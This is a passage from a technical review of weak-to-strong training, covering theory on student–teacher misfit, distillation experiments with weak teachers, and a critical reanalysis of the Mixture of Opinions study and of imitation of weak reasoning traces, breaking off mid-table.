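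*Transcendence* also shows that a single teacher can be enough for this kind of gain. Suppose a weak teacher gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. A perfect copy of the teacher would always answer that question correctly at a low temperature. The teacher would too, so a fair test has to run both at a low temperature. A second teacher becomes useful on questions where the first one's most common answer is wrong.

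Written reasoning complicates the argument because a language model generates one token at a time. The most probable next token may not lead to the most common final answer, especially if correct solutions begin in many different ways.

Flouro and Chadwick argue that a developer should average the teachers' probabilities before training, because a student finds one combined target easier to match than several conflicting ones. But if $\bar T$ is the weighted average of the teachers' distributions $T_i$, then

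$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(T_i\,\|\,S) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar T\,\|\,S) + \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(T_i\,\|\,\bar T)$$

The last term measures the teachers' disagreement and does not depend on the student. Removing it lowers the loss but does not change the direction of any training update. So training on the teachers' average produces the same student as training on all the teachers separately, apart from sampling noise.

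### Why a student may not copy its teacher's errors

A student's earlier training may make some of the teacher's errors hard to learn. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple version of this idea for models that predict numbers. They call the difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak teacher's the misfit, and showed that

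$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

with everything measured in squared error. For example, take two test questions whose correct answers are both 0, so that a model's predictions form a point in a plane and the truth is $(0,0)$. The teacher predicts $(3,4)$, for a total squared error of 25. Suppose the student can represent only points on the horizontal axis. The closest it can get to the teacher is $(3,0)$. The misfit is 16 and the student's error is $25-16=9$. The student inherits the horizontal part of the teacher's error and cannot learn the vertical part.

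The proof assumes that the student finds the best fit to the teacher's predictions and that the true function is among those the student can learn. These functions must also form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Training only a linear final layer on top of a frozen network satisfies this condition, but fine-tuning a whole language model generally does not. A second version of the theorem allows for limited data and for a student that can only approximate the true function, but adds error terms.

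Charikar and colleagues tested the result on three molecular datasets, using a large pretrained model as the student and much smaller ones as teachers. The student's gain closely tracked the misfit. On one dataset, they trained the student separately on each of eight teachers and ranked the results by teacher error minus misfit. The student with the lowest value, 0.90, was also the most accurate, but its actual error was 1.07, so the simple inequality did not hold exactly.

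Misfit, the disagreement between student and teacher, helps only when the student starts with better knowledge than its teacher. Charikar and colleagues ran simulations with the models swapped, so that the one with the better representation of the data taught the worse one. Misfit then matched the accuracy that the student lost relative to its teacher. Disagreement alone is therefore not evidence that the student has improved.

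In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) relax some of the assumptions and extend the result to classification and to cross-entropy, the kind of loss used in supervised fine-tuning. When the student's functions do not form a convex set, they consider blends of $k$ strong models, with an additional error term that shrinks as $k$ grows.

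*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes both the convexity condition and the requirement that the student can represent the truth. Different training data or random seeds would have produced different weak teachers, and several of those teachers could have led to the same student. The student is more likely to beat its own teacher if its predictions are close to the average of the teachers that could have led to it. In one linear regression example, a large enough student converges to that average.

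Xu and colleagues suggest an ensemble of teachers as a practical approximation to the average. Using several models helps because averaging can remove errors peculiar to one of them, but errors common to all the possible teachers would remain.

Outperforming the weak teacher is also easier than learning the correct function. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a setting where the strong model's earlier training and the weak labels are both biased. In that setting, training on the weak labels does not lead to the correct function, and mixing the two biased sources generally does not either.

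In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain how a student model can correct its teacher's errors in classification. They start with a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by weighting those two words and ignoring the rest, so it learns nothing beyond the rule. A student that starts with a good representation of meaning will tend to treat paraphrases alike. If a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled paraphrases, this student cannot reproduce the wrong label without also getting the paraphrases wrong.

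The theory needs two properties. Robustness means that the student gives neighbouring examples, such as paraphrases, the same label. Expansion means that correctly and incorrectly labelled examples have enough neighbours in common. Its strength, $c$, is roughly the guaranteed ratio between the share of wrongly labelled examples that a set of correctly labelled ones reaches through its neighbours and the share of correctly labelled examples in that set. For a fully robust student, and under some further conditions,

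$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with the weak labels} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate of the weak labels. With no expansion, the bound simply adds the teacher's error rate to the student's disagreement with the teacher. With enough expansion, the last term becomes negative.

In the test on film reviews, the rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, while the student's worst error on these reviews over five training runs was 4%. The rule mislabelled 33% of the positive reviews it covered, and the student's worst error on those was 35%, so the student did not correct the rule's mistakes there. Measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, in line with the theory.

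The same mechanism could apply to reasoning traces, though the theorem covers only labels. Suppose a weak model occasionally writes that 8 + 5 + 3 + 12 = 38 but usually gets similar sums right. A student that treats similar sums alike would have trouble learning the mistake. If the weak model always made the same mistake, the student would see few correct examples of similar sums to keep it from copying the mistake. A second weak model could then help by supplying correct examples.

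### Several weak teachers

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends the geometry of misfit to several teachers. In the two-question example, a teacher at $(3,0)$ has an error of 9 and one at $(1,4)$ has an error of 17. But the student can represent only points on the horizontal axis, so its error is 9 after learning from the more accurate teacher and 1 after learning from the less accurate one.

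When the student learns from a weighted average of the teachers' labels, its error is

$$R(w) = A + \Big\|\sum_j w_j\,\tilde e_j\Big\|^2$$

where $A$ is the error it would have with correct labels and $\tilde e_j$ is the part of teacher $j$'s error that it can represent and will therefore inherit. The ambiguity decomposition applies to the squared term. Disagreement between teachers helps, but only disagreement in the errors that the student would inherit.

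An inaccurate teacher can therefore be useful. Suppose the student inherits an error of +2 on a single quantity from its teacher. Adding a second teacher with an error of −5 cancels the error if the first teacher has a weight of 5/7 and the second 2/7. A second teacher with an error of +3 would be more accurate than the one at −5, but no positive weight on it would help. The weights matter too, because giving equal weight to teachers with errors of +2 and −8 would leave an error of −3, which is worse than using the first teacher alone.

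The developer cannot generally find the best weights by comparing the teachers' predictions. Three teachers could predict 13, 14 and 15 whether the true value is 10 or 14. Li and Cai construct two cases in which two teachers make identical predictions but the truth differs. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. The developer needs some correct labels to tell such cases apart. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how many differences between the teachers remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

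These results hold for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, when error is measured as squared error. Fine-tuning a language model on written reasoning is much more complicated, so the theory gives no formula for choosing weak models. But it gives a reason to doubt that accuracy or raw disagreement will reliably identify the best ones.

Experiments on combining weak labels have had mixed results. Lang and colleagues cite evidence that most methods for combining weak rules do not significantly outperform a majority vote once the final classifier has learned from the labels. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, report gains of over 30% over alternative methods when the test data differed from the training data. Under such shifts, ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its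 teachers. Their method learns how much weight to give each teacher while training the student. The learned weights favoured the more accurate teachers, so accuracy may still be a useful guide in practice.

### Reversed distillation in image models

Researchers studying image classifiers had faced a similar problem several years earlier in working out where gains came from. In knowledge distillation, a student learns from the probabilities that a teacher assigns to every category, usually alongside the correct label. The usual explanation for why this helps is that the probabilities contain useful information, such as that a picture of a cat looks more like a dog than a lorry. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, using teachers that were worse than their students.

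On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the network ResNet18 scored 75.87% after normal training. Learning from the smaller MobileNetV2, which scored 68.38%, raised ResNet18's accuracy by 1.41 points. A ResNet18 teacher trained for a single pass over the data, with an accuracy of 15.48%, still raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 2.27 points, compared with 2.67 for the fully trained teacher.

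The paper attributes much of this benefit to regularisation. If the correct label is $q$, which gives a probability of 1 to the right category and 0 to the rest, distillation in its simplest form trains the student on

$$(1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,p_T$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's probabilities and $\lambda$ is their weight. Label smoothing, a standard way to prevent overconfidence, replaces $p_T$ with equal probabilities for all categories. A poor teacher might therefore help simply by making the target less extreme.

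To test this, Yuan, Tay and colleagues replaced the teacher with an earlier copy of the student, and then with an artificial distribution that favoured the correct category and treated all the others equally. The results for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 were:

| Source of the additional target | Gain in points |
|---|---:|
| Fully trained ResNet18 | 2.67 |
| ResNet18 after one pass | 2.27 |
| Earlier copy of the student | 2.58 |
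| Artificial distribution | 2.50 |
| Equal probabilities (label smoothing) | 0.94 |

The artificial distribution produced almost the whole gain even though it contained no information about which categories resemble each other, so most of the gain didn't require a better teacher's knowledge. The form of the target still mattered, since ordinary label smoothing produced only about a third as much gain. The student also had the correct labels throughout, whereas in weak-to-strong experiments the student sees only the teacher's labels.

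*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) proposes that distillation is useful only if it beats label smoothing, which requires no teacher. All the distilled students in its experiment did. Distillation from the 15% accurate teacher also beat label smoothing, with a gain of 2.27 points compared with 0.94. But the artificial distribution did slightly better than that teacher, so beating label smoothing does not prove that a gain came from the teacher's knowledge.

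The label-smoothing explanation fits text models less well. Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, compared the two methods on four text classification tasks. Label smoothing always made models less confident, while distillation from a larger teacher made them more confident. When the smaller DistilBERT taught the larger BERT, the student became less confident on three of the four tasks, but far less than with label smoothing. Sultan concludes that students inherit both knowledge and confidence from their teachers.

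Learning from the weaker DistilBERT changed BERT's accuracy only slightly, by −0.6, +0.3, +0.4 and +0.2 points on the four tasks. DistilBERT students did slightly better on three of the tasks with another DistilBERT as the teacher than with the larger BERT. Sultan suggests that the students had too little data to imitate the larger teacher well, but regularisation could also explain that result. Each accuracy comes from a single training seed, so differences this small may be noise.

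## Opinions in the prompt: the Mixture of Opinions experiment

Most of the theory in the previous section concerns students that learn to reproduce their teachers' output. In Mixture of Opinions (MoO), the student instead reads other models' attempts at a question, called opinions, and learns to write a correct solution after them. Chen and colleagues, at LG Electronics' AI laboratory in Toronto, tried this with two students on three sets of mathematics questions and reported an average improvement of 5%. They also trained one of the students without opinions, which makes it possible to estimate how much the opinions helped.

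### How the student learns from opinions

Chen and colleagues start with a pool of models ranked by accuracy on the task. The most accurate is the main model, which becomes the student. The others are its advisers, or "ancillary" models.

For the training data, each adviser receives a question and a few solved examples, then writes its reasoning and a final answer. All of these opinions, right or wrong, go between the question and the reference solution. The advisers also write opinions on every test question, again with a few solved examples.

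The opinions always appear in the same order, during and after training. Chen and colleagues do this for consistency, but it also means an opinion's position reveals which model wrote it. If the model that writes the fourth opinion is usually right, the student can learn to rely on that opinion.

One of their training examples concerns two flights to New York. Carrie can get 20% off a Delta flight that costs 850 dollars, or 30% off a United flight that costs 1,100, and the question is how much she would save by choosing the cheaper one. After the discounts, Delta costs 680 dollars and United costs 770, so the answer is 90. The example contains seven opinions:

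| Opinion | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 160 | Subtracts one discount from the other |
| 2 | 90 | Correct |
| 3 | 90 | Correct arithmetic, but names United as the cheaper flight |
| 4 | 170 | Treats the Delta discount as the saving |
| 5 | −90 | Subtracts the higher price from the lower |
| 6 | 90 | Correct |
| 7 | 90 | Correct |

The reference solution follows. It works out both discounts, both final prices and the difference between them.

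A student could learn several habits from examples like this. It could choose the most common answer, which is correct here, or copy the adviser with the best record. It could check the steps and find that opinion 1 never calculates the price of either flight. It could also ignore the opinions and solve the problem itself. Each habit can lead to a correct answer, so accuracy alone does not show which one the student learned.

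### Models and settings

The smaller student was Llama-3.1-8B. Its advisers were two other Llama models (Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) and three Mistral models. The larger student was Phi-3-medium, and its advisers were the rest of the pool, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

Chen and colleagues trained on all 7,473 GSM8K training questions, all 7,500 from MATH, and a random 7,500 of the 97,467 in AQuA-RAT. They made five passes over the data and updated the student after every four examples, which gave about 9,300 updates per benchmark. They generated answers by taking each model's most probable next token at each step.

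To save memory, they stored each model parameter in 4 bits, where 16 is common, and did the same for the untrained models they compared against. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the corrected matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, so together they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. Chen and colleagues set both $r$ and $\alpha$ to 16. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, they would train about 131,000 numbers and leave 16.8 million fixed. This limits how training can change the student, but the same limit applied to their ordinary fine-tuning baseline.

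### The reported gain

Chen and colleagues compared MoO with three alternatives. In few-shot prompting, the untrained student sees some solved examples before the question. They tried between one and 32 examples and reported the best result on the test questions, which slightly favours this baseline. In plain SFT, the student trains on the same questions and reference solutions as in MoO but sees no opinions. In Mixture of Agents (MoA), the untrained student reads the other models' answers, along with solved examples, and writes a final answer. The accuracies were as follows:

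| Student and method | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Few-shot prompting | 73.46 | 47.83 | 29.30 |
| SFT | 66.64 | 43.70 | 31.82 |
| MoA | 60.27 | 37.99 | 19.74 |
| MoO | 75.98 | 53.15 | 35.28 |
| **Phi-3-medium** | | | |
| Few-shot prompting | 82.26 | 55.12 | 36.24 |
| SFT | 82.49 | 57.88 | 41.84 |
| MoA | 81.14 | 53.01 | 35.97 |
| MoO | 85.29 | 62.01 | 42.31 |

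MoO had the highest score in all six comparisons. Chen and colleagues do not specify which baseline their 5% refers to, but the figure is consistent with two of them. Averaged over both students and all three benchmarks, MoO scored 4.9 percentage points higher than SFT and 5.0 points higher than few-shot prompting. However, a developer who had tried both could use whichever worked better for each student and benchmark, and MoO beat that choice by an average of only 3.1 points.

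The gain over SFT was also much larger for Llama (7.4 points on average) than for Phi (2.5 points). On MATH, Phi gained only 0.47 points over SFT, or about 24 questions out of 5,000, which is half a standard error.

Llama's gain was larger partly because SFT on the reference solutions made Llama worse. Its accuracy fell from 73.46% to 66.64% on GSM8K and from 47.83% to 43.70% on AQuA-RAT. The GSM8K drop is almost four standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it.

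One possible reason is that the reference solutions are unlike anything Llama would write. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, argue that models learn better from familiar text, and that this helps explain why model-written solutions are often better training data than human-written ones. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which learned more and lost less of its general ability when its own responses replaced the reference ones.

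Llama's few-shot score may also have been unusually low. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B no solved examples and asked it to think step by step. It scored 80.13% on GSM8K and 40.13% on MATH, both several points higher than the MoO-trained version. The two studies used different settings and perhaps different questions, so the scores are not directly comparable. But storing parameters in 4 bits can lower accuracy, and GSM8K's short solved examples may have led Llama to write less reasoning. So part of MoO's gain could be recovered accuracy that Llama had lost because of the set-up.

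Phi's prompts also included opinions from Gemma-2-9B, which was already more accurate than Phi on AQuA-RAT and MATH. On MATH, Phi with opinions from all the models scored only 0.67 points higher than Gemma alone, so a developer interested in that benchmark could have used Gemma and skipped the training. On AQuA-RAT, Phi with MoO scored about four points higher than Gemma, so copying Gemma cannot fully explain the gain.

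### How much of the gain needs the other models

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama with parts of the method removed:

| Version of MoO | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 75.98 | 53.15 | 35.28 |
| No Mistral advisers | 75.59 | 51.57 | 35.18 |
| No advisers | 74.22 | 49.02 | 34.23 |
| Opinions reduced to their final answers | 71.34 | 48.03 | 33.23 |

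Without any advisers, Llama still scored well above plain SFT. It kept 81% of MoO's gain over SFT on GSM8K, 56% on AQuA-RAT and 70% on MATH:

| | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full gain over SFT, in points | 9.34 | 9.45 | 3.46 |
| Gain without advisers | 7.58 | 5.32 | 2.41 |
| Additional gain with advisers | 1.76 | 4.13 | 1.05 |

It is not entirely clear what Llama was given in the version without advisers. The description of the method mentions only the advisers' opinions. If there were no others, removing them would leave the question and the reference solution, which is plain SFT. But Chen and colleagues also write, in a figure caption and in their discussion, that the student itself supplies an opinion. In that case, Llama would still have been given an attempt it had made before training.

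The scores support the second reading. Llama scored 7.58 points higher on GSM8K without advisers than with plain SFT, a difference of more than four standard errors. If the two training sets had been identical, a difference that large would have to come from randomness in training, and the smaller differences in these tables would then be very weak evidence of any real effect.

The flight example does not settle whether the prompt included the model's own opinion, because its seven opinions are not labeled with model names. If the example comes from Phi's training data, Phi's seven advisers account for all seven opinions, and none is Phi's own. Llama had only five advisers, so it would have seen six opinions including its own.

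If Llama did see its own earlier attempt, much of its apparent improvement may be a recovery of accuracy lost during SFT. The untrained Llama answered 73.46% of GSM8K questions correctly, so a student that learned only to copy those attempts would get the same score. Copying alone would produce 73% of MoO's gain over SFT on GSM8K and 44% on AQuA-RAT.

Using few-shot prompting as the baseline avoids this problem. Llama without advisers beat few-shot prompting by 0.76 points on GSM8K, 1.19 on AQuA-RAT and 4.93 on MATH, which is 30%, 22% and 82% of the full gain with advisers. The advisers therefore accounted for most of the gain on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, but against this baseline the full gain on GSM8K was only 2.5 points instead of 9.3.

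MATH is different because copying cannot explain the result. The untrained Llama scored 29.30%, plain SFT raised this to 31.82%, and training with what was probably its own opinion raised it to 34.23%. Llama may have learned to correct its own attempts or benefited from working on each problem twice, neither of which requires another model.

### Whether the advisers' contribution exceeds the noise

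The advisers add about 23 correct answers on GSM8K, 21 on AQuA-RAT and 52 on MATH. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, according to *Natural Language Fine-Tuning* (2024).

The formula for separate samples of questions gives these differences standard errors of about 1.7, 3.1 and 1.0 points. Each difference is 1.0 to 1.4 times its standard error, so none would be statistically significant by itself. All three are positive, which is some evidence of a real effect. Their average is 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 4.7.

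A paired comparison would be more precise, but it requires knowing which questions each version of Llama got right, and the published tables contain only totals. The GSM8K difference would be significant if fewer than about 11% of the questions were answered correctly by only one version. The thresholds are about 23% for AQuA-RAT and 14% for MATH. Shares that low are possible because both versions started from the same model.

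None of this accounts for randomness in training, because Chen and colleagues report one score per condition, with no repeated runs. One of the more stable fine-tuning methods mentioned earlier had a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. If MoO varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the same size as the advisers' average contribution.

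### What the student takes from an opinion

The three Mistral models were the weakest advisers, with accuracies between 42% and 53% on GSM8K. Removing them lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.39 points on GSM8K, 1.58 on AQuA-RAT and 0.10 on MATH, or between five and eight questions on each benchmark. Chen and colleagues conclude that even the weakest advisers contribute slightly, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

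The two Llama models alone produced most of the gain from advisers. Adding them raised accuracy by 1.37, 2.55 and 0.95 points on the three benchmarks, while adding the Mistral models afterward raised it by the much smaller amounts above. If the gain came mainly from mixing model families, the Mistral models should have helped more, since they are less closely related to the student, though their lower accuracy may have offset that advantage. Chen and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that using only the smallest models as advisers helped very little, partly because those models tended to repeat themselves.

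Reducing the opinions to their final answers lowered Llama's scores more than removing the advisers did. With only the final answers, Llama scored 2.88 points lower on GSM8K than it had without advisers, and about one point lower on each of the other benchmarks. Its GSM8K score was also lower than with few-shot prompting. If the version without advisers contained a single full solution by the student itself, that solution was apparently more useful than several bare answers. Each of these differences is also less than two standard errors.

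This result counts against the idea that Llama had simply learned to vote. Bare answers are enough to count votes and, because the opinions came in a fixed order, to give some advisers more weight than others. If Llama had been doing either, removing the reasoning should have made little difference. Chen and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the student relies on the advisers' reasoning steps.

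However, the longer opinions also put several times as much mathematical text into each training example, and the student may have learned from that text directly. A version of the experiment with full reasoning taken from different questions would help separate these explanations, because it would keep the amount of text but remove any help with the problem at hand.

### Training or help at answer time

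In MoO, the student gets extra help on every test question, which could explain its improvement. Chen and colleagues argue that the improvement comes mainly from training, because the other models' answers did not help the untrained student in MoA. They suggest that training teaches the student to attend to correct reasoning.

The results do show that training matters once the opinions are in the prompt. Llama scored 15 to 16 points higher with MoO than with MoA on every benchmark, and Phi scored 4 to 9 points higher. The comparison is imperfect because the MoA prompt also included solved examples and was worded differently.

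The untrained Llama used the other models' answers badly. Its five advisers averaged 56.4% on GSM8K, 38.1% on AQuA-RAT and 18.1% on MATH. With MoA, Llama scored 60.3%, 38.0% and 19.7%, close to what it would have scored by copying one of them at random. Phi's MoA scores were far above its advisers' average and only slightly below its own few-shot scores, so it may have mostly ignored them. These patterns fit the claim that a model of this size has to learn how to use opinions, though they could have other causes.

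The reply does not establish that the training makes the student better at mathematics by itself. That would require testing the trained student without opinions, which Chen and colleagues did not do. The GSM8K results for Llama leave two gaps:

| | Answers without opinions | Answers with opinions |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 73.46 | 60.27 |
| Trained on reference solutions only | 66.64 | not tested |
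| Trained with opinions | not tested | 75.98 |

If the student kept its 75.98% without opinions in the test prompt, a developer could discard the advisers after training. If it fell back towards 66.64%, MoO would be better described as a way of training a model to combine answers. Existing results suggest that having opinions at answer time is important, because Llama did worse whenever Chen and colleagues removed the advisers or their reasoning. But they changed the training data and the test prompts together, so either change, or both, could have caused the drop.

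### Missing controls

A majority vote over the same opinions would be the control that needs the least compute, since the advisers have already produced them, but its accuracy is hard to predict. Suppose Llama's five advisers were each right 56.4% of the time on GSM8K and made independent errors. The vote would be right 62% of the time if all wrong answers to a question matched, but at least 88% of the time if no two did. MoO's 76% is in the middle of that range. The advisers' errors are probably correlated, which would make the vote less accurate.

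A stronger test would compare MoO with a vote over several answers from the student alone. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) took the most common of five answers from Llama-3.1-8B on a subset of GSM8K, which raised accuracy from 73.93% for a single answer to 87.33%. Their single-answer score was almost the same as Chen and colleagues' few-shot score, but the vote added 13.4 points and MoO added 2.5. The prompts and questions differed, so the gap might be smaller in a direct comparison. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) also reports that a vote over three answers consistently beat a single answer, with larger gains for smaller models.

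Such a vote would take about as much computation as MoO. Llama's advisers have nearly 40 billion parameters in total, and the computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to a model's size. Running all of them and then the student takes about as much computation as generating six answers with the student, ignoring the work of processing the longer prompt.

The same applies to training. Chen and colleagues could have filled the prompt with six different attempts by Llama, which would be the single-source condition in the two-by-two design described earlier. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) already trains a model to combine eight solutions sampled from one model, and *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model on prompts that contain its own candidate solutions. If six attempts by Llama worked as well as Llama's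 attempt plus five advisers', the gain would not depend on having different models.

MoO and SFT also differed in the amount of training text. In the flight example, the seven opinions are about five times as long as the reference solution. How much this matters depends on whether the student was trained to predict the opinions or only received them as input, which Chen and colleagues do not specify.

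They used the SFT module of TRL, Hugging Face's training library. Their plain SFT baseline joined each question and solution into a single text, and TRL trains on every token of such texts by default. In an older version of the documentation, Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, developers have to set up an option to exclude the prompt from training. A reply in the forum thread *Fine tune with SFTTrainer* confirms that the library trains on both instructions and completions unless configured otherwise. The default for single texts is the same in the current documentation, *SFT Trainer*, but the library now excludes the prompt when a dataset stores prompts and completions separately.

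If Chen and colleagues kept the default, the student was also learning to write the opinions, including the wrong ones. In the flight example, the opinions would make up roughly four-fifths of the text the student learned to predict. MoO would then combine two methods, using the weak traces both as context and as text to imitate. This could also explain why Llama, without any advisers, did so much better than it did with plain SFT. Learning to write its own earlier attempts would have kept it closer to its usual style and might have offset the harm from the reference solutions.

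Two more runs would resolve much of this. One would train the student only on the reference solution while still showing it the opinions. The other would train it on the opinions and the reference solutions as separate examples, with the same total number of tokens, and test it without opinions. If the student did just as well in the second run, it would not need the advisers at answer time.

Chen and colleagues planned to filter out incorrect opinions and to compare MoO with other training methods. They also suggested that MoO could work for a student model as large as GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as an adviser, but the largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with the same models or larger ones.

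## Weak traces as the text to imitate

A student trained to write weak traces itself can then work without the weak models, unlike one trained with Mixture of Opinions, but it may also learn the weak models' mistakes. How much this harms the student depends largely on whether the developer can discard wrong traces and on what the weak models had learned beforehand.

### Imitation without an answer key

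In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) tested imitation in a setting where nobody knows the right answers. The student was Llama2-70B, and its teachers were Llama2-7B, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. The researchers split each training set in half. The teachers learned from the reference solutions to one half, then wrote traces for the other half, for which the student had the questions but no reference solutions.

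Plain imitation worked badly. Gemma-2B solved 25.2% of GSM8K, and a student trained on all its traces solved 29.0%. The same student solved 56.5% without any training when its prompt contained four of Gemma's traces as examples. On MATH, the trained student solved 10.0% and Gemma solved 11.6%, a difference of only eight questions out of 500.

Yang and colleagues then filtered the traces. They prompted the student with four weak traces, had it answer every training question, and kept only the questions on which its final answer matched the teacher's. Two models rarely agree by chance on an open-ended problem, so these answers were more likely to be right. With Gemma as the teacher, the best student trained this way solved 60.1% of GSM8K. That is 31 points better than plain imitation but less than four points better than the prompted student, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the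 damage done by plain imitation.

The agreement filter also made it possible to control for complementary knowledge, because each question that passed had one trace from the weak teacher and one from the student, both with the same final answer. Although the weak model had helped to identify trustworthy answers, training on the student's own traces generally worked better than training on the weak model's. On OlympicArena, a harder set of problems, a Llama3-70B student did better with the weak traces (12.8% against 9.6%), but that is a difference of ten questions out of 313.

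Weak traces were more useful as examples of what to avoid. Preference learning trains a model on pairs of solutions to the same question, making one more probable relative to the other. Yang and colleagues treated the student's most frequent answer as correct. If the weak trace reached that answer, they preferred it to a student attempt that didn't. Otherwise, they preferred a student attempt that reached that answer to the weak trace. With Llama2-7B as the teacher, this raised the student's GSM8K score from 62.6% to 66.2%. When both solutions in each pair came from the student, the score was 62.4%. On MATH, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points, while a variant raised it by 1.0 to 2.2.

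Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, used contrast in a similar way for models that act in simulated environments, such as an online shop. They merged a weak model's attempts into a tree, so that successful and failed attempts shared their opening actions and then split. Llama2-13B, already trained on expert demonstrations, had an average reward of 51.5 on a set of household tasks. Preference training on the splits in Llama2-7B's attempts raised this to 56.0, and imitating the best path in the tree raised it to 57.5. The environment scored every attempt, so the developers had much the same information as an answer key would provide.

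### Small teachers with reinforcement learning

Yuan and colleagues also used plain imitation, but their teachers were Qwen2.5 models already trained with reinforcement learning on MATH training problems. Most of these teachers had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has extra mathematical pretraining, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

Each teacher answered the harder MATH training problems (levels 3 to 5), writing one trace per problem and always choosing the most probable next token. (A later section covers sampling many traces from a weaker model.) Yuan and colleagues made three datasets from these traces: all the traces, only those with a correct final answer, and only those with an incorrect one. They then fine-tuned all of the student's parameters.

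The results on MATH-500 for five of the teacher–student pairs were as follows:

| Student | Teacher | Teacher alone | Student before | After all traces | After correct traces | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B | 0.5B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| 7B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| 14B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| 14B | 7B | 77.8 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
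| 32B | 14B | 80.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 82.2 |

The second row is the case from the first section, in which correct weak traces helped the student nearly as much as reinforcement learning did. The weak traces also worked better than LIMO, a set of high-quality reasoning traces. The same student scored 70.4% after training on LIMO.

Pairing the 14-billion-parameter student with the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher is a stricter test, because that teacher scored lower than the student on all five of the study's benchmarks. The student still gained 8.0 points when trained on all the traces and 13.8 when trained on only the correct ones. In the last two rows, the teachers were smaller than their students but 16 and 20 points more accurate, so those pairs are weak-to-strong only in size.

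Making the teacher stronger eventually made little difference. For the 32-billion-parameter student, replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with the 7-billion one improved the MATH score by 11.4% in relative terms, but moving to a 32-billion-parameter teacher added only 0.4%.

### When imitation makes the student worse

Training on all the traces from the smallest teacher, a 0.5-billion-parameter model, lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 60.2% to 52.0% on MATH-500 and from 25.6% to 16.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. If the student learns by imitation, its scores should fall toward the teacher's. A perfect imitator would have dropped to the teacher's 32.2% on MATH-500, and the student's drop was about three-tenths as large.

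Yuan and colleagues' adapted recovery formula, which leaves out the student's starting score, still gives this run a positive result:

$$\frac{52.0-32.2}{80.2-32.2} = 41\%$$

Before any training, this student would have scored 58%. Measuring from the student's own starting point gives

$$\frac{52.0-60.2}{80.2-60.2} = -41\%$$

The choice of measure makes almost no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, because its accuracy was close to the student's. Correct traces recovered 94% of the gap on either measure. The original formula also becomes unstable when the teacher's accuracy is close to the ceiling. The 32-billion-parameter student "recovered" 187.5% of its gap on MATH-500 when trained on all the traces from the 14-billion-parameter teacher, because that gap was only 1.6 points, or eight questions.

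Removing the incorrect traces of the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher reversed the harm. The student scored 69.2% when trained on only the correct traces, 17 points higher than when trained on all of them, even though it saw less text. For this pair, the teacher was useful only when the right answers were available to filter its traces.

### What a student can learn from wrong traces

Incorrect traces can nevertheless improve a student. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter student with traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher:

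| Benchmark | Questions | Before | All traces | Correct only | Incorrect only |
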